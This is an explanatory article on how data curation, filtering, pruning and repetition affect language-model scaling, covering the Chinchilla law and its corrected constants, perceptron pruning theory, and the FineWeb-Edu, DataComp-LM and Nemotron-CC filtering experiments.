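# Data quality, filtering and pruning as ways to stretch limited training text

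## nostalgebraist's arithmetic of text and where data quality enters it

Data curation is the choice of which text to train a language model on. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, most of it from the web. They start with all the raw text available, called the pool, then remove duplicates and filter out documents that fail a rule or score low on a quality classifier. Some also prune the dataset by ranking its examples by a score and keeping only a chosen fraction.

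Developers curate data mainly to get a better model from the same amount of computation. Since 2022, curation has also come up in arguments about the supply of text. Scaling research implied that language models were limited more by the amount of training text than by their size, and one reply was that better text can substitute for more text. Saving computation and stretching supply are separate benefits. A developer with text to spare gains from any selection that reaches the same performance with less computation, but one who has already used the whole pool gains only if the selection produces a better model than training on all of it, even though selection discards part of the pool.

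The argument about supply uses a few measured quantities. Researchers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset during training. Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

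### The Chinchilla law

In early 2022 most of the largest models had seen about 300 billion tokens each, because developers had been spending extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that habit by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses, which most people call the Chinchilla law:

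L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The term in N is the loss added by having a finite model, and the term in D, the data term, is the loss added by having finite text. The data term shrinks slowly. Doubling the text cuts it by about 18 percent, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens. The law includes no information about the text except the number of tokens, so a token of spam adds as much to D as a token from a textbook.

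In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this formula to two DeepMind models in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. DeepMind had used about the same amount of compute to train each one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

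Gopher's data term is nearly five times its model-size term. Adding parameters to Gopher without limit would lower its loss by at most 0.052, to 1.941, which is still slightly worse than the loss of the much smaller Chinchilla. Such small gaps can matter because, as nostalgebraist explained to a commenter, a model makes most of its progress in loss while it learns the basics of a language, and the insights people care about come later and lower the loss much less. Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements of the real models support this. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

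Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. According to the scaling law, a better use of the same compute would have been to train a far smaller model on about 6.7 trillion tokens. nostalgebraist added up all the corpora he knew of and got 3.2 trillion tokens, which he considered a generous estimate, so there did not seem to be enough text to train such a model.

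### What survives the corrected constants

The constants in the formula turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. They got

L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 + 1.8172

Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The original fitting program stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The published exponent was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

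The corrected constants change the post's results considerably. Gopher's data term falls from 0.251 to about 0.132, and Chinchilla's from 0.163 to about 0.075. A larger Gopher could now match Chinchilla without more text, but it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly eight times the compute. The optimal amount of text for PaLM's compute falls from 6.7 trillion tokens to about 2.7 trillion, less than the 3.2 trillion that the post had counted. A table by Hoffmann and colleagues, based on a different method from the fitted formula, had already suggested a lower figure. It pairs 3.7 trillion tokens with about one and a half times PaLM's compute.

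So the shortfall for PaLM came largely from a badly fitted scaling law. Under the corrected law, the shortage still arrives, but about one generation of models later than the post implied. The best amount of text still grows roughly with the square root of compute, and a run with ten times PaLM's compute would be best trained on about 8.4 trillion tokens.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that such a formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts poorly when fitted to small runs and tested on runs with up to fifty times the compute. The third digit of its estimates therefore deserves little trust at the scale of trillions of tokens.

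### Quality in the post and its comments

In the post, nostalgebraist treated data quality mostly as a threat to supply, granting that not all data is equally good and observing that if good models need stricter filtering, that is bad news for data scaling. This follows from the law because filtering lowers D, and the formula has no term for quality that could offset the reduction. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead speculated that larger datasets would help only when the data is high-quality.

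In the comments, nostalgebraist agreed that the constants depend on the data as well as on the architecture and training routine. This applies to the constants that determine how loss varies with D, not only to the floor of 1.69. But he thought the groups training large models all used qualitatively similar datasets, so the conclusions should apply to all of them.

That expectation looks about right for ordinary web text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the formula to DeepMind's runs on C4, a public web corpus, instead of its runs on the company's own collection. Their constants give a data term of about 0.133 for Gopher's 300 billion tokens, compared with 0.132 from the corrected law. But both collections are broad and web-heavy, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately changes the text.

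### Reading the same text again

The post also dismissed training on the same tokens several times, which is the easiest way to get more of them. nostalgebraist later called this dismissal one of the post's weakest points and wished for a version of the Chinchilla experiment with multiple epochs. Repetition matters for curation too, because a developer who keeps only a small part of the pool will usually have to train on that part more than once.

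Muennighoff and colleagues ran roughly the experiment he had wished for, with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their account starts from a simple assumption: each further pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. The passes then add up as a geometric series, which they approximate with

effective tokens = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The effective token count is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss as the repeated text. U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs beyond the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The fit gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the last. Four epochs give about 3.7U effective tokens, sixteen give about 10.6U, and no amount of repetition gives more than 16.4U.

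Direct measurements agree with the formula when data is repeated only a few times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens. The formula also closes the original gap in nostalgebraist's post, since it makes a little over two epochs on 3.2 trillion tokens equivalent to the 6.7 trillion that PaLM's compute seemed to require.

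The formula is too optimistic at the high end because its curve can flatten but never turn upward, whereas real models can overfit, memorizing the training text and getting worse on anything new. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) therefore count every repeated token at full value in the data term and add a separate penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with the number of extra epochs (R) and the size of the model (N) and shrinks with the amount of unique text (U). They then trained the configurations each law predicted to be best. For 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, the 2023 formula's recommended configuration was 950 million parameters and seven epochs, which reached a perplexity (loss on an exponential scale) of 19.3. The full version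 of the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which reached a perplexity of 17.7.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted law. In their tests, a token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half at four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs in runs with 300. Under the 2023 formula, it falls to half only after about 25 epochs. With the same corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that the harm from limited unique text rises with model size. The Chinchilla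 law cannot express this because it adds separate terms for model size and data.

All three studies used small models, mostly under about 2 billion parameters, and the damage from repeating data depends on the training recipe. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, cut the penalty measured by Lovelace and colleagues by about 70 percent. Training for a few epochs still seems to do almost no harm. A large model trained on a fixed corpus probably can't reach the ceiling of sixteen times U, at least with standard settings.

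### How much text there is now

In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, far above the post's figure of 3.2 trillion. Xu and colleagues still cite that work on the supply of text in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one is adjusted upward for training on the same text several times and downward for text too poor to use, but those adjustments are far too small to explain the gap. Developers have also trained models on much more than 3.2 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Z.ai used 28.5 trillion to train GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026.

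This growth came from extracting much more text from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, into collections such as FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, and the DataComp-LM pool, with 240 trillion. The post had counted corpora that laboratories had already assembled and described. Better curation did not produce the growth, since curation can only remove text. The growth weakens the post as a forecast of when text would run short. It doesn't show whether well-chosen text can replace missing text, because for several years hardly anyone needed to test that.

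### Two places for quality in the law

Quality could enter the formula as a multiplier on the number of tokens. If each token of curated text is equivalent to q ordinary tokens, the data term becomes 410.7/(qD)^0.28, and q = 2 has the same effect as doubling the text. Whether selection makes the pool as a whole more useful depends on how much text it discards and how much compute is available.

Under the 2023 repetition formula, the q needed to justify a filter that keeps a quarter of the pool rises with compute. A developer with compute for one pass over the whole pool can instead train on the selected quarter for four epochs. This gives 93 percent as many effective tokens, so filtering helps if q exceeds about 1.07. With compute for four passes over the whole pool, the filtered run takes sixteen epochs, and q must exceed about 1.4. As compute grows without limit, the threshold rises to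 4, the inverse of the fraction kept. An overfitting penalty like the 2026 one would make heavy repetition of the selected quarter even less useful. The same filter, with the same q, can therefore help a developer who is short of compute and hurt one who is short of text.

Quality could also change the constants. Lowering the coefficient 410.7 has the same effect on the data term as applying the multiplier q. Changing the floor of 1.69 is harder to interpret because text can have a low floor when it is repetitive and easy to predict, and a model's loss on such text is no guide to its usefulness. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared filters, they scored their models on 19 language tasks instead of using loss.

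Constants are also hard to compare across studies. Lovelace and colleagues found that the C4 constants used in the 2023 work explained only 71 percent of the variance in that work's own single-epoch runs on C4, while a fresh fit explained 99 percent. The corpus was nominally the same, and only the processing and training code differed. A change in a constant is evidence about quality only if everything except the choice of text stays fixed.

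Improving the exponent could help more than improving any other constant. Lowering the multiplier is worth the same factor in tokens at every scale, while raising the exponent makes each further increase in text shrink the data term by a larger factor. Halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.28, but would take four times as many at 0.5.

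## Theory and image experiments on pruning: Sorscher et al. (2022)

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made the boldest case for curation in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They argued that choosing training examples well enough could make error fall exponentially as the dataset grows, rather than as a power law. Under a power law, each further cut in error takes a multiple of the data already used. In their example, going from 3 percent error to 2 percent might take ten times as many random examples. Under an exponential law, adding a few well-chosen examples would be enough. Their experiments used image classifiers, but they named PaLM's training text as a dataset that someone might prune.

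### The model

The theory concerns perceptrons, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "plus" or "minus" according to the sign of the sum. Its weights define a flat boundary through the space of inputs. The model has four steps:

1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels P random inputs. The labels contain no errors.
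2. A "probe" student scores each example by its margin, the distance by which the example falls on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Examples with a large margin are easy, and those with a small margin are hard.
3. The experimenter keeps the fraction f with the smallest margins and discards the rest.
4. A new student trains from scratch on the fP examples that remain.

The new student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees. Sorscher and colleagues calculated this error for very large N with a method from statistical physics, and the results closely matched simulations with N = 200. The calculated error depends on the number of examples per weight (P/N), the fraction f, and the angle θ between the probe and the teacher.

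A rough calculation shows where the two laws come from. A student with error ε disagrees with the teacher only on inputs that lie between their two boundaries, and a random input lands there with probability ε. The other examples teach it almost nothing. Suppose that each informative example cuts the error by a fixed small proportion. With α random examples per weight, the error then follows

dε/dα = −c·ε·ε, so ε = 1/(cα)

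One factor of ε is the chance that an example is informative, and the other is the remaining error. If every example is informative, the first factor drops out, leaving dε/dα = −cε, so the error falls exponentially. In the full calculation, the information gained per random example falls toward zero as 1/α. With increasingly harsh pruning, it levels off at 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) per example.

### Conditions for the exponential

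The fraction f has to shrink as the pool grows. At any fixed f, the error falls exponentially for a while and then returns to the 1/size law, because the student eventually becomes so accurate that even most of the "hard" examples are easy for it.

Keeping the hardest examples also helps only if the initial pool is large. When examples are scarce relative to the number of weights, keeping the hardest does worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easiest works better. Hard examples give fine detail about the boundary, but with so little data the student has not yet learned the boundary's general direction.

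Finally, the score has to be very accurate. If the probe is 10 degrees away from the teacher, and so mislabels about 5.6 percent of inputs, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. Harsh pruning keeps examples near the probe's boundary, and when the probe is imperfect, many of them are far from the teacher's boundary. Exponential improvement can continue indefinitely only at θ = 0, where the probe already has the teacher's weights and a developer would have no need to train the student.

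### Fewer training examples from a larger pool

The error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. When the student's error is ε, only about one raw example in 1/ε is informative, so finding each informative example takes about 1/ε examples from the pool. Over the whole of training, the pool needed to reach error ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, the same law as for training on everything. Halving the error takes only a fixed number of extra training examples, but the pool must be about twice as large. Sorscher and colleagues note that in the extreme case of an infinite pool, the student recovers the teacher perfectly from a kept set of any size.

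So pruning of this kind saves training examples, and with them compute, but it doesn't save the raw data that nostalgebraist was worried about.

Dohmatob (2026) proves an exception in *Hard Way, The Only Way*. When P is much larger than N, the best strategy in a related model is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The error then falls as N/P, rather than as the square root of N/P when training on the whole pool, so pruning produces a better model from the same raw data. But the comparison overstates the benefit of pruning, because the slower rate is typical of squared loss and similar training objectives, and the students in the 2022 model already get the faster rate from the full pool. Language models don't train on squared loss, and the experiments that illustrate the result use a perfect scorer.

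Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, compared small and large datasets with good and poor labels. Keeping all the data was best in three of the four combinations. Pruning down to the hard examples was best only when data was abundant and the labels were good, and a developer who is running out of text does not have abundant data.

### Tests on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions on ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network, using SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On all three, error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept when a large initial dataset was pruned heavily. The switch from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones also appeared on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, error stayed above a power-law limit when the probe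 was trained for only 4 epochs, but fell below it when the probe was trained for 40. These are good signs for the theory, though the datasets are too small to show how long the faster decline would last.

The practical gain on ImageNet was modest. Sorscher et al. compared ten pruning scores by top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses. The network reached 90.85 percent when trained on all the images.

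| How the images were chosen | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.88 | 88.21 |
| Memorization | 90.66 | 89.03 |
| Label-free prototypes | 90.47 | 88.55 |
| Errors by ten varied models | 89.06 | 88.48 |

The memorization score measures how much a model's chance of labeling an image correctly rises when that image is in its training set. Calculating it takes a great deal of compute. Sorscher et al. developed the prototype score, which takes less. They clustered images by their internal representations in a network trained without labels, and counted an image as hard if it was far from the center of its cluster. Because the score needs no labels, something like it could also work on large unlabeled datasets.

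With either score, dropping 20 percent of ImageNet lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Dropping the same share at random lowers it by about one point. None of the ten scores beat the full dataset at any fraction tested, so the benchmark shows that pruning can reduce training but not that it can stretch limited data. ImageNet may be an unusually hard case, since its makers had already removed many uninformative images. The scores also tended to remove nearly all the images in some classes, so the researchers had to guarantee each class at least half the images it would have kept if all classes were pruned equally.

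### Why scores fail when little is kept

Such stripping is a mild form of a general problem. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, try to explain an earlier finding that most scores do worse than random choice once 30 percent or less of the data remains. With a large pool, keeping the best-scoring fraction amounts to keeping everything in one region of the data and rejecting the rest. Adding raw data doesn't help, because new examples from the rejected region are rejected too. They prove that, for a large enough network and a score that uses the labels, pruning beyond a certain level leaves the model worse than one trained on a random subset, however large the pool.

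The perceptron avoids this problem because its boundary is flat and its labels are clean, so examples near the boundary determine the answer everywhere. In one of Ayed and Hayou's demonstrations, the labels were noisy, and the "hardest" examples were largely those that had received the less likely label. When they kept only 20 percent of the examples, the two classes roughly swapped places. Label-free scores avoid that distortion, but pruning with them still leaves the model with no information about the rejected region. A flexible language model seems closer to this case than to the perceptron, because a training set without recipes is unlikely to teach it much about cooking.

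Their remedy is to use part of the budget, such as 10 percent, for random examples from the rejected region and give them extra weight. This removes the permanent error, but they say it doesn't reliably beat random pruning.

### Pruning web text by perplexity

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested pruning on text in *When Less is More*. They started with 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already gone through rule-based filters. They ranked passages by perplexity under a reference model and kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking. Keeping the middle worked best, and keeping the lowest part, which is the easiest text to predict, worked worst. Pruning by two other, more elaborate scores, including one of those tested on ImageNet, did about as well as pruning at random.

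For models with 124 million parameters, keeping the middle 50 percent improved test perplexity by 0.97 percent over the full pool, and keeping the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. All these models trained on 33 billion tokens, or 4.4 epochs of the full pool, so the pruned runs went through their text roughly 9 and 15 times. This is a fair test of whether pruning can stretch limited text. Pruning helped, but the gain is small, worth roughly 9 percent more text by the corrected Chinchilla law and the 2023 repetition formula.

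The best pruning scores came from a 52-billion-parameter reference model trained on a much larger collection of text. Pruning with a 124-million-parameter reference model gave results 2.2 percent worse than that, and worse than not pruning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best model trained on pruned data beat the one trained on the full pool by 1.5 percent. Some randomly pruned sets also beat the full pool, so not all of that gain can be credited to the scores.

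### Acceleration and advancement

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, extend the perceptron model to separate two benefits of curation that can't be told apart by comparing models at one training budget. Curation gives acceleration if the model reaches a given error with fewer examples than without it. It gives advancement if the error stays lower even with unlimited training data. The benefit of acceleration alone shrinks as training continues.

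Advancement requires a correctable mismatch between the training data and the target, the data on which the developer wants the model to do well. If the expected loss on the uncurated data is the same function as the expected loss on the target, training on the uncurated data already finds the minimum, so no other selection can reach a lower loss. In the perceptron version, one teacher labels the training data and another labels the target. Pruning beats keeping everything only when the teachers differ, in which case discarding examples whose labels conflict with the target gives a lasting gain.

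To test this on language models, Wang and colleagues used SlimPajama, which has seven domains, such as books, code and Wikipedia. They compared uniform mixing, which weights all domains equally, with five methods that optimize the weights. The table gives final perplexities for uniform mixing and for TANDEM, the method with the lowest perplexity in the matched setting.

| Setting | Uniform, 160M parameters | TANDEM, 160M | Uniform, 1.1B | TANDEM, 1.1B |
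|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches training text | 19.71 | 19.66 | 17.16 | 17.05 |
| Target is a domain left out of training | 49.19 | 40.24 | 40.03 | 34.72 |
| Pool cut to 300 million tokens | 28.60 | 26.02 | 28.14 | 25.85 |

The small difference in the top row is well within the variation between runs. One of the other methods led by 3.5 points partway through training but lost the whole lead by the end, as expected from acceleration. With a mismatched target, however, all five methods kept a large lead.

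Selecting individual examples gave the same pattern. The group continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on either 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages or a selected 60 percent of them. The full pool gave the lowest loss when the target was more of the same web text. When the target was a collection of math problems with solutions, the best selection method gave an average score of 31.3 percent on eight math benchmarks, compared with 17.2 percent for the full pool. Selection helped here only when the average page in the pool suited the target poorly. Scoring examples without reference to the target worked worse than choosing them at random.

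The bottom row of the table comes closest to a real shortage of text. The proof assumes unlimited data, but a small pool can create a mismatch by itself, because with equal weights the model sees the smallest domains so many times that it overfits them. TANDEM reduces that repetition. It reverses about a quarter of the increase in loss caused by the smaller pool for the 160-million-parameter model, and about a sixth for the larger one.

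## Filtering experiments with text to spare: FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM

The best-known experiments on filtering text for language models started with far more text than the models would train on. Researchers fixed the architecture, training settings and number of training tokens, trained a model on each version of the dataset, and compared the models' benchmark scores. They didn't compare losses, because on any test text, the model trained on the most similar dataset has an advantage.

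This design isolates the effect of changing the text, but it doesn't penalize a filter for discarding text. If every model trains on 350 billion tokens, a filter that leaves 1.3 trillion tokens is at no disadvantage to one that leaves 15 trillion. The two main studies date from June 2024, and newer corpora have since surpassed the datasets they produced.

### Making FineWeb

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built FineWeb at the company Hugging Face. They trained more than 70 models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, to decide which processing steps to use. For each version of the data they trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The final pipeline has five steps:

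1. Extract the text from the raw HTML of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text, but it contains many menus and other boilerplate, and models trained on it scored lower.
2. Drop adult sites, pages that a classifier does not identify as English, and pages that fail the rules DeepMind used for Gopher's training text, such as limits on repetition. This leaves about 36 trillion tokens.
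3. Remove near-duplicate pages within each snapshot, which leaves 20 trillion.
4. Apply most of the rules from the older C4 corpus. The most effective C4 rule drops every line that lacks closing punctuation, but the team left it out because it would have removed about 30 percent of the text.
5. Drop pages on which very few lines end in punctuation, many characters are in repeated lines, or most lines are very short. These three rules cost about 22 percent of the text and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

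Removing duplicates across all the snapshots left only 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them scored little better than one trained with all the duplicates left in. The team had expected this method to work better than removing duplicates within each snapshot. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. This is likely because good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls, so deduplication removes them from the older snapshots and leaves the junk.

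FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include many copies of the same pages. By the team's own test for duplicates, the collection supplies at most about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, not far above the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist counted in 2022.

### Filtering for educational value

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, rate the educational value of 460,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. They focused the prompt on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that research abstracts would not get all the top scores. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the collection.

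After 350 billion training tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 33 percent for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57 percent, compared with 46. The open dataset that came second on MMLU was the Common Crawl part of Matrix. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the Matrix model needed 300 billion to reach a similar score. The paper describes this as almost 10 times fewer tokens, though the ratio is about eight. Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so the comparison covers only about the first nine points above chance.

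The filter also changed the mix of subjects, leaving FineWeb-Edu with a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic writing and code, while the FineWeb model had lower perplexity on broad web text and social media. Part of the benchmark gain therefore probably comes from moving the training text closer to the subjects of the exams. Under the distinction between acceleration and advancement, this closer match could give a lasting benefit, but only on targets that resemble the exams.

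### DataComp-LM

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned the fixed-recipe design into a public competition. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl before 2023 and set five training scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Entrants choose the text, train a model with the standard recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. The main score, CORE, averages the scores on 22 of those tasks, each rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

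The organizers ran 416 baseline experiments. In one set, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters to compare ways of filtering text that had already gone through rule-based filters and duplicate removal.

| Additional filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Pages that many others link to | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 |
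| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small reference model | 29.0 |
| High confidence under the same reference model | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than adding no further filter. The best filter, fastText, is a simple classifier that looks at words and short word sequences. It needs little computing power and runs on ordinary processors. The organizers could not sufficiently test how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

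The choice of examples for training the classifier mattered about as much as the choice of method. The classifier learns to tell "good" documents from random web pages, then estimates how likely each page is to be one of the good ones. When the good documents came from Wikipedia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages scored 35.7 on CORE. With a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, similar to what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the score was 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from using instruction-style text, which combined a synthetic collection of requests and answers called OpenHermes 2.5 with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A model trained at the same scale on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus filtered without a quality classifier, scored 36.9, so filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia was probably worse than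 using no classifier.

Keeping the top 10 percent of pages gave that score of 41.0, while keeping 15 percent gave 39.8 and keeping 20 percent gave 38.7. The organizers therefore used the 10 percent threshold for DCLM-Baseline, their own dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, one trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on CORE, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. With the training recipe held fixed, DCLM-Baseline thus needed at most half the compute to match FineWeb-Edu's score.

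Li, Fang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics. It scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, close to the 66.2 percent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is much less controlled because the models also differed in their training recipes, and the DataComp-LM run ended on data that was 30 percent mathematical text. Meta trained its model far beyond the point where more text helps much. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, going from 7 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens to 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens lowers loss by only about 0.04, even if the text is equally good, so a small improvement in a model in that range can look like a very large reduction in the compute needed.

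### How much text the filters could waste

The classifier tests trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, from a starting pool of 7.85 trillion, about 57 times as many. DCLM-Baseline contains about 1.6 percent of the full 240-trillion-token pool. The same share of the smaller pool would be about 124 billion tokens, so training would cover the selected text roughly once. The 10 percent threshold's advantage over the 20 percent threshold therefore applies when training takes only about one pass. The tests don't show which threshold is better for a developer with enough compute to use the larger selection several times.

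Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that about 80 percent of each dataset, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, consists of near-duplicates, which leaves about 0.2 trillion and 1.0 trillion distinct tokens, respectively. The 2.6-trillion-token run must then have trained on the average distinct passage two or three times, which is still within the range where repetition does little harm.

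### Leaked questions

A filter that selects text resembling questions and answers might select copies of the benchmark questions. To check this, Li, Fang and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), removed the matching text, and trained another model. Its scores rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 percent on HellaSwag. Literal copies therefore do not explain the results on these two tests, though the search would miss paraphrased questions.

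*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, used several quality classifiers to rank benchmark samples among ordinary documents. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked the samples so high that keeping the top 5 percent of documents would retain almost every leaked sample, making leaked samples about 20 times as common in the training data. The removal test suggests that this concentration did not inflate DCLM-Baseline's MMLU score, but it could matter in a corpus with more leaks before filtering.

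### Higher scores without lower loss

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the usual explanation for why classifiers work, which is that they find web pages similar to a small high-quality collection. They filtered a large web corpus with classifiers trained on different collections, then trained models with 350 million parameters on progressively smaller selections, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC's easier questions, but loss on the high-quality collection usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the high-quality text than no filter did.

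The explanation lies in how the classifier ranks pages. An ideal classifier ranks a page x by the ratio

p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

where p_HQ is the probability of the page in the high-quality collection and p_LQ is its probability in ordinary web text. A page can rank high because it is very unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not typical of the good collection. The filter therefore favors the part of the good collection that is most unlike the web. When the group divided one collection into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top part, but sharply raised it on the bottom part. The top part also happened to be closest to the benchmark.

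This makes it hard to treat classifier filtering as a multiplier on the number of tokens. More text of the same kind should lower the loss on that kind of text, but classifier filtering can raise benchmark scores while also raising the loss, even on text the developer chose as an example of high quality. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that training on higher-scoring pages did not generally help models predict lower-scoring pages. A claim such as "one filtered token is worth three ordinary ones" therefore makes sense only for a particular benchmark.

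### Corpora that keep more text

Later dataset builders have tried to keep the benchmark gains while discarding less text. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA found that, of the pages in one snapshot that either the FineWeb-Edu or the DataComp-LM classifier rated as high-quality, only 10 percent got a high rating from both. They therefore used three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three ratings. They also stopped applying hand-written rules to highly rated pages, because those rules had been removing about 18 percent of the best text.

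The resulting dataset, Nemotron-CC, also contains synthetic text, which a language model produced by rephrasing web pages or turning them into questions and answers. The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73 percent of which came from the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Distinct real tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
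| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The third row is the most relevant to a shortage of text. The full Nemotron-CC roughly matches DCLM-Baseline while containing over four times as much distinct text, so a developer could train on it for much longer before repetition became a problem. The high-quality part has the best scores, but almost half of it is synthetic, so selection alone can't explain those scores.

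Another successor, *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), chooses its classifier's training examples by adding candidate text near the end of a model's training and checking whether the model's scores improve. This takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train a new model for each candidate. After 100 billion training tokens, a model trained on the resulting selection of about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb had an average score of 45.9, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb.

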